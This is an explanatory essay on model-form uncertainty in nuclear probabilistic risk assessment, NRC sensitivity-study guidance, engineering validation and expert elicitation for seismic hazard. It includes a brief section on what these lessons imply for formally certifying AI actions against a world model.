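# Model-form uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment and engineering validation, and what it predicts for certifying AI actions

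## Probabilistic risk assessment, validation and the uncertainty in a model's structure

Model-form uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model's structure and assumptions are right, as distinct from uncertainty about the numbers that go into it. Engineers face it whenever they must judge the safety of something they cannot repeatedly test to destruction, such as a nuclear reactor or a store for radioactive waste. They build a mathematical model of the system and base decisions on its predictions. Even with correct arithmetic and good data, those predictions can be badly wrong because the model treats two failures as unrelated when one fault can cause both, or because nobody thought of a particular way for an accident to begin. The nuclear industry and its regulators, who use probabilistic risk assessment, have worked on this problem for decades, as have the specialists who check computer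 simulations against experiments.

### How analysts build a risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists accident sequences, estimates how often each occurs, and adds up the frequencies. For a nuclear plant, the usual first result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Analysts begin with initiating events, which are events that could start an accident, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each happens. For each event, they then assume it has occurred and identify every combination of further failures that would lead to core damage, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its outline of the method.

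They lay out these combinations in an event tree. It starts from the initiating event and branches on whether each system the plant needs to respond works, such as whether the reactor shuts down and whether emergency cooling starts. Every path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either safe recovery or core damage. The NRC calls each branching point a "top event", and for each one the analysts draw a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes. An "or" gate means that any one of several faults is enough to cause the failure, as when a valve sticks or an operator forgets to open it. An "and" gate means that all of the faults must happen, as when a system fails only if both of its pumps do.

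Analysts have, or can at least estimate, a probability for each basic event at the bottom of the fault tree, such as a pump failing to start. These events include operator errors, and the estimated chance that an operator fails at a defined task is called a human error probability. The method lets analysts use the failure records of parts to estimate how likely a whole system is to fail, even if that system has never failed.

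The frequency of a sequence is then a product:

frequency of the sequence = frequency of the initiating event × probability of each later failure, given everything that has already gone wrong

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the cooling that should follow fails one time in a million, the sequence contributes one core damage accident per billion years. The core damage frequency is the sum of such products over all the sequences that end in core damage. Much of the trouble with model structure comes from having to estimate the probability of each failure given everything that has already gone wrong, and from having to include every sequence in the sum.

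The method took a while to win acceptance. According to Bartel's history of the first full-scale PRA, *WASH-1400* (2016), General Electric's statisticians at the Hanford plutonium reactors proposed something like it in 1953 but soon found that they could not get realistic probabilities out of it. The first full-scale PRA was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, which put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics complained that its summary made the results look far more certain than they were. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis largely agreed in 1978, though it praised the fault trees and endorsed the use of the method in regulation. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small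 loss of coolant, a class of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as more important than people had thought. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made this general policy. PRA was to complement the older "deterministic" rules, under which a plant must withstand a fixed list of accidents, and defence in depth, the principle of never relying on a single safeguard. According to Coyne (2024), of the NRC's research office, that policy still guides the agency's work on risk methods.

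### Kinds of uncertainty

A PRA models chance, so it contains some uncertainty by design. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness. Nobody can know on which day a pipe will break, so the model gives a frequency. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the frequency may be wrong, or the tree may lack a branch. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot remove randomness. Kutej and Rass (2026) point out in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* that more data will only improve the estimate of how the random quantity varies.

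The distinction between randomness and epistemic uncertainty is partly a convention. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) cites ecologists who count randomness as epistemic because they think a process looks random only to someone who knows too little about it. Reactor analysts keep the two apart and divide epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, a scheme that Bensi and colleagues trace to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

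Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure the analyst takes as given, such as how often pipes break, pumps fail or operators make mistakes. Serious failures are rare, so there is little data. Analysts express their uncertainty about each number as a probability distribution, and software carries the distributions through the trees to give a spread of values for the core damage frequency. If two pumps share one estimated failure rate, the software has to vary both together, because treating the two estimates as independent would understate the average chance that both pumps fail. On the whole, though, the methods are mature, according to Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) in the NRC's main handbook on the subject, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*.

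The NRC calls model-form uncertainty "model uncertainty". According to Drouin and colleagues, it arises when analysts could represent some aspect of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the others. Their examples include how the seals on a reactor's main coolant pumps behave after losing their own cooling, and which method to use for estimating operator errors. Analysts usually pick one approach and then check whether a different assumption would change the decision. Less often, they build a logic tree whose branches are alternative models or values, each with a weight.

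This definition depends on experts disagreeing. Where the field has settled on a "consensus model", one with a published basis, peer review and wide use, Drouin and colleagues consider that adopting it essentially removes the need to address the uncertainty. That rule is workable for a regulator who has to make a decision, but it is a weaker guide to the truth because a whole profession can agree on a wrong model. Bensi and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers the gap between a model's prediction and reality, whether or not anyone disputes the model.

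Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the model leaves out, knowingly or not. A plant's owner may have no earthquake PRA, or may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. Typical PRAs also omit the effects of ageing and of how well the organisation runs, because analysts have not agreed on how to include them. Analysts can try to show that a known gap would not matter much by making a deliberately pessimistic calculation. They cannot do this for an unknown gap, so the NRC relies on measures such as safety margins. Rasmussen's team wrote in 1975 that there was no way to prove they had considered every accident sequence that contributed to the risk, although they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

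### Two pumps

A risk estimate can depend heavily on the model's structure. Suppose a plant has two identical cooling pumps, either of which is enough on its own, and each fails to start with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Two pumps of the same make, maintained by the same crew, are unlikely to fail independently. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several redundant parts fail. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that both fail because of the same incorrect maintenance. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables both. Shared causes then produce a double failure with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The other 95% of failures remain independent and add (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million, for a total of about 51 in a million.

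| Chance that both pumps fail, per million demands | Each pump fails with probability 0.001 | Each pump fails with probability 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 1 | 9 |
| 5% of failures have a shared cause | 51 | 158 |

A threefold error in the failure rate, which would be large for a common component, changes the independent model's answer only ninefold. The rate would have to be wrong by a factor of seven to raise that answer from 1 to 51 in a million. Good data on single pumps would not show which model is right, because each pump fails once in a thousand demands under both. Distinguishing the models requires records of pairs, and even with the shared cause, both pumps fail together only about once in 20,000 demands. Adding a third pump widens the gap. The independent model then gives one in a billion, while a shared cause that disables all three keeps the figure near 50 in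 a million, about 50,000 times higher.

In the mid-1960s, contractors for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, made the first attempts to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. According to Bartel, the commission attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents, and it did not publish the study.

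The pump example also shows why parameter and model-form uncertainty are hard to separate. The independent model is the shared-cause model with the shared fraction set to zero. An analyst who never considers shared causes has the wrong structure, but one who includes the fraction and admits to not knowing its value has turned the same uncertainty into a parameter with a distribution. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that where a new parameter value amounts to a subtle change in the form of the model, one can argue that "no precise distinction exists between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty". They keep the two categories because analysts handle them differently, using distributions for parameters and usually alternative assumptions for structure. Even so, an analyst can quantify a structural uncertainty only after someone has recognized it.

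### Verification and validation

Simulation specialists' models are mostly differential equations, for the flow of heat or the stress in a part, which a computer solves approximately. These specialists use "verification" to mean checking that the computer solves the equations correctly. A committee of the US National Academies splits this into code verification, which tests whether the program carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in the particular quantity the engineer wants. Code verification relies on problems with known answers, and an undiscovered error remains possible however many of these the program gets right.

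Validation means checking a model's predictions against observations of the real system for a stated use. The use matters because a model can predict the average stress in a component well but the maximum stress badly, which makes it adequate for some decisions and dangerous for others. The committee also insists that both activities measure the size of a difference rather than give a yes or no.

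Validation differs from calibration, in which engineers adjust a model's parameters until its output fits the data. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, stress that calibration gives no estimate of accuracy, because the adjusted model must still be tested on new data. Even at the best parameter values, the model's output may differ from reality, and statisticians call this difference the model discrepancy. The validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared the model with data, and it is often smaller than the range in which they want to use the model.

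"Model form uncertainty" has a more concrete meaning in engineering validation than at the NRC. Roy and Oberkampf measure it as a distance between predictions and experimental results, in the units of the predicted quantity, such as newtons of thrust from a nozzle. A PRA's main estimate has no comparable check. When Rasmussen's team published their estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. The expected number of melts over that period is 0.01 at the estimated rate and 0.1 at a rate ten times higher, so seeing none would be unsurprising in either case.

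In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware, "verification" means proving that a system meets a specification relative to a model. In engineering simulation, verification produces an estimate of numerical error rather than a proof, but neither kind of verification compares the model with the world.

### Certificates for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending formal verification to the behaviour of AI systems. Their scheme needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system or its output against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate, which is a checkable proof or probability bound.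 Model structure matters because the certificate holds for the real world only as far as the world model does. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions that could be wrong, that a world model makes them explicit, and that it should include its own uncertainty. They also work through what is in effect the two-pump calculation: if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in *n* cases, both fail at most once in *n*² cases. They apply this to a self-driving car that detects objects with different sensors. With *n* at 1,000, a verifier could produce a valid proof of the one-in-a-million bound from a world model that assumes independence. But if 5% of each sensor's failures came from something that blinded both, such as heavy snow, the car would miss objects about 51 times in a million.

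## Sensitivity studies: does the decision survive another assumption?

An analyst who doubts that two failures are independent can rerun the calculation with a shared cause and see whether the answer still supports the same decision. Engineers call this a sensitivity study, and it is the NRC's usual way of handling model-form uncertainty. If a proposal looks acceptable under every credible assumption, experts don't have to agree on which one is right.

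Drouin and colleagues wrote the NRC's procedure for plant owners who use a PRA to support a request to the agency, such as one to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer, and for the NRC staff who review those requests.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

The analyst starts by listing the debatable choices the PRA depends on, for example by working through the requirements of the industry's PRA standard one at a time. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), provides a generic list. The analyst adds any choices specific to the plant.

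Analysts need further assumptions to assess a reactor that has not been built. They cannot walk through it or interview its operators, they may not know where it will be built, and they have to borrow failure data from other plants. They therefore assume that the builders will follow the drawings and that the staff will run the plant as its designer intended. Drouin and colleagues warn applicants to expect the NRC to hold them to such assumptions as the design progresses. New designs also raise physical questions, such as how cooling systems driven only by gravity will behave.

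Next, the analyst drops uncertainties that don't affect the decision. A longer outage for a diesel generator matters only in accidents where the plant loses grid power, so the analyst can often ignore uncertainties about other accidents. The analyst has to consider them if the decision also depends on the plant's total core damage frequency.

For each remaining item, the analyst records which part of the PRA it affects, what the PRA currently assumes, how an alternative would change the model, and whether the current assumption is pessimistic. A pessimistic assumption can exaggerate one risk and hide the importance of another. For example, PRAs often follow licensing rules in assuming that a plant's batteries last two to four hours after a loss of power, although they should last several hours longer if operators switch off equipment they do not need. The analyst can drop assumptions that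 rest on a consensus model, but must add any new uncertainties from modelling the proposed change.

Then the analyst swaps in alternative assumptions. Drouin and colleagues call an alternative credible if it has a sound technical basis. Under the NRC's guide, which EPRI quotes, it should have some precedent, such as use by other analysts, but an exhaustive search is not required. Suppose nobody has calculated whether some equipment would keep running after its room lost cooling. In a pessimistic PRA, the analyst assumes that it always fails, and the alternative is that it needs no cooling. Analysts also often multiply a number by 2, 5 or 10, which Drouin and colleagues consider meaningful only if there is a reason for the factor.

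A source of uncertainty is "key" if a credible alternative assumption moves the result over the NRC's acceptance guideline, or close to it. Whether it is key depends on the decision as well as the model, so an assumption about pump seals may be key to one request and irrelevant to another.

### An example with pump seals

The best-known acceptance guidelines are in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to a plant's licensing basis. They depend on both the plant's total core damage frequency and the increase that the change would cause. An increase of less than 1 per million reactor-years counts as very small and is normally acceptable. The NRC will consider an increase of between 1 and 10 per million if the plant's total is below 100 per million, but it does not normally consider a larger increase. Similar limits, ten times stricter, apply to large early releases of radioactivity.

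The plant and numbers in this example are illustrative. The seals on a reactor's main coolant pumps need cooling. If they lose it, they may leak badly, and a plant without power cannot replace the lost water. Suppose a lasting loss of seal cooling happens 100 times per million reactor-years, and that any resulting bad leak damages the core. All other accidents damage the core 40 times per million reactor-years. The owner wants to spend longer on diesel maintenance, which would raise the frequency of lasting cooling loss from 100 to 110 per million reactor-years. Specialists disagree about how often the seals would leak badly after losing cooling. The probability is 20% under model A and 80% under model B.

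| Per million reactor-years | Seal model A | Seal model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total core damage frequency before the change | 60 | 120 |
| Increase caused by the change | 2 | 8 |
| Result under the guidelines | Acceptable, because the total is below 100 | Not normally acceptable, because the total is above 100 |

The owner is not proposing to touch the seals, yet the choice of seal model affects both numbers and reverses the decision.

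An analyst who had used model A could have found this out without knowing that model B existed. The quickest check is to suppose that the seals always leak badly, which gives a total of 140. Drouin and colleagues use a standard ratio for this:

risk achievement worth = core damage frequency if the event is certain ÷ core damage frequency as estimated

Here the ratio is 140 ÷ 60, or about 2.3. The total stays within the guideline only if the ratio is no more than 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7, so the analyst cannot dismiss the seals. The analyst next finds the leak probability at which the decision changes. The total reaches 100 when the probability is 60%, so the specialists need only consider whether any credible model gives a higher probability. Model B does, which makes the seals a key uncertainty.

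This is the simplest of four cases because the doubt affects only one basic event. No probability can exceed 1, so an event that passes the check is, taken by itself, safe against every model of its probability, including those nobody has proposed.

Often the doubt affects several basic events together. For example, the method for estimating operator errors affects every human error probability in the PRA. The analyst cannot add up the separate ratios and has to set the probabilities of all the affected events to 1 at once and recalculate. If the result still meets the guideline, the same guarantee covers the whole group.

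The third case is doubt about the logic of the trees. The PRA may treat one pump as enough for an emergency that needs two, or it may omit an initiating event. The analyst then has to redraw the trees for each alternative, which can take a lot of work. Drouin and colleagues allow a shortcut when the disputed part comes late in a sequence that is by then already rare enough to meet the guideline, whatever happens afterwards.

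Finally, several uncertain assumptions can apply to the same accident, and changing them together may have a larger effect than the sum of changing each alone. For example, after a loss of grid power, a plant's survival depends on how soon the grid returns, whether the crew can repair the diesel generators and how long the batteries last. These factors are connected because many diesel generators need battery power to start. Analysts have to decide for themselves which assumptions to test together.

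### What happens when an alternative fails

A proposal with a key uncertainty can still be approved. The owner can narrow the request, refine the PRA, or offer compensatory measures and monitoring. For example, posting someone to watch for fires can make up for a missing fire barrier, but not where the danger is a sudden electrical explosion. Drouin and colleagues describe a hypothetical example from EPRI's 2012 guide, in which an owner wants to extend the permitted outage of a cooling system from three days to seven. The result may at first exceed the guidelines. The owner removes some pessimistic assumptions from the fire analysis, adds compensatory measures, and meets them. Some sensitivity cases then come too close to the limits, so the owner identifies further measures.

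Replacing pessimistic assumptions is legitimate if the new ones are better. But owners have a strong incentive to look for pessimistic assumptions when their first result is too high, and no matching incentive to look for optimistic ones when it is low. Looking for optimistic assumptions is therefore left largely to peer reviewers and the NRC's staff.

EPRI's 2008 guide gives a fuller example, in which a hypothetical plant wants to double the time between tests of an emergency pump that injects water at high pressure. If that pump and its backup both fail, the operators must lower the reactor's pressure so that other pumps can work. The analysts assume that doubling the interval doubles the chance that the pump fails to start, from about 1.1% to 2.3%. A change of this kind may raise core damage frequency by at most 1 per million reactor-years. In most of the cases below, the analysts set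 a number to its 95th percentile, the value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Assumption changed in EPRI's example | Increase in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | Above the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 0.39 | No |
| Main pump's failure rate while on standby | 2.0 | Yes |
| Operators' chance of failing to lower the pressure | 1.1 | Yes |
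| Backup pump's chance of failing to start | 0.50 | No |
| Behaviour of molten core material, on very pessimistic assumptions | 0.39 | No |
| Backup pump, with common-cause failures of the diesels | 0.56 | No |
| Backup pump, with failure to restore grid power | 0.60 | No |
| Backup pump, diesels and grid power together | 0.74 | No |
| Backup pump, with operators' failure to lower the pressure | 1.4 | Yes |

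The base case passes comfortably, but three of the eight alternatives fail. EPRI concludes that the main pump's failure rate and the operators' error probability are key. The owner would then have to show why the base case deserves confidence, or offer something like closer monitoring. No strict numerical limit applies to a sensitivity case, so this last step is a matter of judgement.

The exercise is useful, but it is a weak test of the model's structure because all eight alternatives change numbers and leave the trees as they are. The first alternative raises a structural question, whether the pump's chance of failure really grows in proportion to the time since its last test. EPRI suggests defending that assumption with operating experience and does not run an alternative to it. EPRI also does not run a case that combines the two worst results. The main pump's failure rate affects every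 sequence that contributes to the increase, so its fivefold effect should raise the operator case's result from 1.1 per million to between 5 and 6 per million. Running the combined case would not have changed which uncertainties were key, but it would have shown the decision-maker a much larger number. The combination might also be very unlikely, which we can't determine from the table.

EPRI expects combined uncertainties to partly cancel because it believes the base model is realistic and has no significant bias. This is reasonable for many small, unrelated errors, but cancellation doesn't protect against a single wrong assumption used throughout the model, such as independence between failures.

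### Consensus models

Drouin and colleagues introduce pump seals as an example of model uncertainty, but they also list two manufacturers' seal models among their examples of consensus models. If model A were a consensus model for the owner's request, the analyst would not need to run model B. Any remaining doubt would be treated as parameter uncertainty, with a distribution around the 20%, and the possibility of 80% would count only if someone had made the distribution wide enough to include it.

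As a safeguard, consensus status applies only to a particular use, so a model that is good enough for one request may not be for another. As a further safeguard, where a subject has several consensus models, they should give similar results, and if they do not, the analyst has to treat the choice between them as uncertain. Common-cause failures have two such models. Agreement between them is only mildly reassuring, because two methods fitted to the same records of past failures can be wrong in the same way. When Drouin and colleagues wrote in 2017, there was no agreed list of consensus models and no formal process for making one. EPRI had compiled a list of candidates in 2006, but the NRC had not reviewed it.

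The practical case for the rule is strong. PRAs have assumed since their earliest days that initiating events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and making every owner defend that assumption in every request would achieve little. Common models also make plants easier to compare. The drawback is that nobody looks for a mistake that the whole profession shares.

### How large the structural effects can be

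Some evidence suggests that structural choices can matter far more than the statistical uncertainty that PRA software focuses on. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* reports that two earlier case studies, Reinert and Apostolakis (2006) and Knudsen and Curtis (2002), found model uncertainty to be orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty. Both looked at success criteria, the PRA rules for how much equipment has to work, and used a plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps as their example.

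The two-pump system shows how this can happen. If either pump is enough and 5% of failures have a shared cause, the system fails about 51 times per million demands. If a better calculation of heat and flow showed that both pumps were needed, any single pump failure would disable the system, and it would fail about 1,950 times per million demands, 38 times as often with the same pumps. Under the independent model, the ratio is about 2,000. Tripling each pump's failure rate only triples the original rate of 51 per million.

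Two case studies of one kind of system do not establish a general ratio, and El-Shanawany's own example has a much smaller effect. It concerns a gas-cooled reactor in which some control rods have failed to go in. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, suppresses the reaction for some hours, and operators must inject nitrogen before the xenon decays. The standard PRA assumes the worst case of three hours and gives the operators a 0.1% chance of failing. El-Shanawany instead spread the available time over 3 to 24 hours. He used nominal probabilities and a formula for the benefit of extra time that he chose for its simplicity. The average chance of failure fell to about 0.065%. The total risk changed by less than a third, but a stuck valve replaced the operators as the largest contributor, so an owner using the PRA to decide what to fix first would have spent the money differently.

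Specialists can name many doubts of this kind. NRC and EPRI's *Workshop on the Treatment of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Uncertainties* (2012) reports a two-day meeting at which invited experts and other participants raised 133 issues: 59 about fires inside the plant, 22 about earthquakes, 22 about accidents during shutdown or at low power, and 30 about what happens after the core is damaged. Model uncertainty predominated in the earthquake and post-core-damage issues. On fires, participants noted that PRAs typically assume a cable fails as soon as it reaches a set temperature, although in tests most cables lasted 30 minutes or more in a damaging fire. Allowing another 20 minutes for firefighting would change the estimated risk by more than a factor of five.

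Testing every alternative and combination is hard. The 59 fire issues alone form 1,711 pairs, and testing some of them would require new trees or new fire simulations. In practice, analysts test only a handful, and the result depends on how well they choose.

### Does a decision need probabilities?

Before writing this guidance, the NRC had to decide whether sensitivity studies were enough. In 2003 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had warned that decisions might not be "truly risk-informed" if analysts did not deal with model uncertainty explicitly. At a November 2004 meeting, Mary Drouin told the advisers that existing documents required analysts to identify key uncertainties but gave little help on what to do next (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment Subcommittee*, 2004). She hoped the committee did not want the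 detailed quantification the NRC had used in its 1990 study of five plants, and suggested leaning towards sensitivity studies.

George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, asked what would happen when a sensitivity study using somebody else's model exceeded the guideline. He said the staff would then have to address the probability that the model was right: "How likely is it that these guys' model is the correct one?" He also questioned analyses that people simply called conservative. He described a widely used method of screening for fire risk that treated everything within a 35-degree plume of hot gas as destroyed and everything outside it as unharmed. He had never seen convincing evidence that the method as a whole was conservative.

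According to the NRC's transcript, the subcommittee discussed a draft of the guidance in December 2007. The agency published the first version in 2009. Drouin's preference largely prevailed, and the 2017 revision kept it.

The best defence of that choice is that a regulator needs a decision that holds up under other assumptions, and can often do without a full probability distribution. The mathematics supports this when every alternative keeps the core damage frequency below the limit, because any weighted average of them is then below it too and there is no need to argue about the weights. This may well be the usual situation for the many small changes that owners propose.

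The defence is weaker when an alternative fails. In the seal example, the average core damage frequency is 66 per million if model B has a 10% chance of being right, and it exceeds 100 per million only if that chance is above two-thirds. The NRC's guidelines apply to mean values, so applying them consistently to an uncertain choice of model requires at least a rough weight for each model. A sensitivity study shows that the weight matters but leaves reviewers to supply it informally, by deciding whether the owner's justification is good enough.

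A second weakness is that the NRC's level of scrutiny depends on the PRA's result. Drouin and colleagues say that the staff would probably audit the PRA when the result is close to the guideline, and would normally reject a proposed change when the result is clearly above it, unless the change reduces the plant's overall risk. When the result is about ten times below the guideline, a qualitative argument that uncertainty does not affect the decision is generally enough. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the model is roughly right, but a structural error can create the margin itself. Assuming independence made the two-pump system look about 50 times safer than it was, and a PRA with the same mistake in an important system would get less scrutiny because of it.

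Apostolakis's question still needs an answer when a named, credible alternative would reverse the decision. On a few subjects, most notably earthquake hazard, the NRC has answered it by asking experts to weight the rival models.

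## Expert elicitation: putting weights on rival models

Expert elicitation is a way to decide how much weight each rival model deserves. Analysts question specialists using a set procedure, record their answers as probabilities, and combine them.

The best-documented case is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which produces a hazard curve giving the estimated annual frequency with which shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. The analysis needs a description of where earthquakes happen, how often and how large, and a "ground-motion model" of how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that large earthquakes in the eastern United States are so rare that scientists do not understand their causes well. Competent specialists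 therefore interpret the same sparse evidence in very different ways.

### From disagreement to a distribution

Hazard analysts represent these disagreements with a logic tree. Suppose specialists disagree about whether a fault near a reactor is active and which of two ground-motion models to use. The analyst might give a weight of 0.3 to the fault being active and 0.4 to the second ground-motion model. The analyst then multiplies the weights along each path through the tree and runs the whole hazard calculation once per path.

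| Path through the tree | Weight | Times per million years that shaking exceeds the design level |
|---|---|---|
| Fault inactive, first ground-motion model | 0.42 | 5 |
| Fault inactive, second model | 0.28 | 20 |
| Fault active, first model | 0.18 | 50 |
| Fault active, second model | 0.12 | 200 |

The weights turn the disagreement into a probability distribution with a median of 20 per million years and a mean, or weighted average, of about 41. The last path has 12% of the weight but contributes 59% of the mean.

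This arithmetic treats the weights as probabilities, which requires the branches to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. The fault branches meet both requirements, since the fault is either active or not. The ground-motion branches probably don't, because both models are approximations that may share data and assumptions, and a better model that nobody has developed may differ from both. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees can meet either requirement.

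If three of four models are near-copies, equal weights give their shared view three-quarters of the total weight. A model missing from the list gets a weight of zero, because the listed weights still add up to 1.

Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the axioms of probability are an obstacle only for someone who thinks a branch represents a model as "true". One could instead read a weight as the chance that a model is the best on the list. Weights read this way satisfy the axioms, but the resulting distribution leaves out the chance that every model on the list is wrong in the same direction.

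### Five pressures at Peach Bottom

Analysts have also used expert weights in reactor risk assessments. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants, NUREG-1150, relied on expert panels for questions about severe accidents, such as how much internal pressure would make the containment building at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania fail catastrophically. Budnitz and colleagues describe how the experts spread their weights over five possible pressures and then debated what those weights meant.

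An expert who puts 20% on a failure pressure might mean that the building has one true failure pressure and there is a 20% chance this is it, which describes lack of knowledge. The expert might also mean that the building would fail at that pressure in 20% of accidents, which describes randomness. According to the study's documentation, each reviewer had "a somewhat different interpretation of the input that was being required". The panel eventually decided that the randomness was generally small and dropped it.

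The two readings can give the same average risk but have different implications for a decision. Suppose half the weight is on failure pressures below the pressure that a certain accident would produce. On the first reading, the building would fail in every such accident or in none, and research on the building could show which. On the second, it would fail in half of them, and research could not change that.

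### Livermore and EPRI

The US Geological Survey reconsidered whether an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, and advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of its conclusions. Two groups then estimated earthquake hazard at eastern reactor sites in the 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same ones.

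Both groups used formal elicitation. Livermore questioned its experts individually about both earthquake sources and ground motion, and combined their answers. EPRI put its earthquake-source experts into teams and questioned each team, but its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order. But a US National Research Council panel reported that Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. This mattered because regulators use the mean, and the size of the hazard affects whether a plant needs strengthening.

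Allin Cornell, the engineer who founded probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in 1968, compared the Livermore and EPRI studies in 1992 and found their medians broadly similar (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026, *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*). But Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of the three sites that the National Research Council's panel plotted. The more general difference was that Livermore's results were much more spread out.

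A wider spread raises the mean even if the median stays where it is. Estimates of hazard often follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity has a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then:

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

| σ | 84th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Share of the distribution below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 69% |
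| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 84% |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 93% |

Two teams could agree that the best estimate is 10 exceedances per million years and still report means of 16 and 74, because one uses a σ of 1 and the other a σ of 2. With a σ of 3, the mean would be 900. The exponent contains σ², so in a very uncertain field the mean depends mostly on how wide the experts make their distributions, which is what they know least about.

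A single expert can have the same effect. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) mentions a participant in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale, would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. Suppose four experts estimate 10 exceedances per million years and a fifth estimates 1,000. The median is 10, but the equally weighted mean is 208.

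Livermore's first investigation, in 1987, found three technical reasons for the gap. The two groups had used different cutoffs for ignoring small earthquakes and different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. The National Research Council's panel pointed out that this explained why the answers differed but not why competent people had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore in the early 1990s traced the differences to how the two groups had questioned their experts. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

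Budnitz and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that procedure was a major cause, but write that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged, and they did not try to work out which study was right. On either account, much of what looked like a scientific dispute came from how people asked the questions.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), with Robert Budnitz as chairman and George Apostolakis among its members. The committee wrote a procedure for future studies, although the sponsors had first considered having it reconcile the two existing ones.

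The committee's main innovation was to separate the roles that experts play. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including rivals to their own. An integrator builds a distribution that represents the range of defensible views. Budnitz and colleagues found that the people running earlier studies had often asked experts to play several of these roles at once without saying so.

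The committee defined four levels of study. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) describes how the levels work in practice.

| Level | Who evaluates the models | How they learn about rival views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually one analyst | Reading the literature |
| 2 | A small team | Also contacting other specialists, including proponents of rival models |
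| 3 | A single team | Also questioning proponents and data specialists at workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams in parallel, whose results a facilitator combines | Workshops, interviews with the facilitator, and feedback on how their choices affect the hazard |

At every level, the aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the views that informed specialists would hold if all of them had done the study. The experts need to agree only that the final distribution fairly represents their field, which Budnitz and colleagues think is much easier than agreeing on a model or even on a probability distribution.

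This aim gives the facilitator a way to handle an outlier. In the five-expert example, the facilitator can ask the panel how many specialists out of a hundred would support the estimate of 1,000. If the answer is one, the outlier's weight falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100, and the mean falls from 208 to about 20. Budnitz and colleagues would do this only when an expert cannot support their position with data or reasoning that the others find solid. This condition is sensible, but it lets the experts who disagree with the outlier judge whether the outlier's support is solid.

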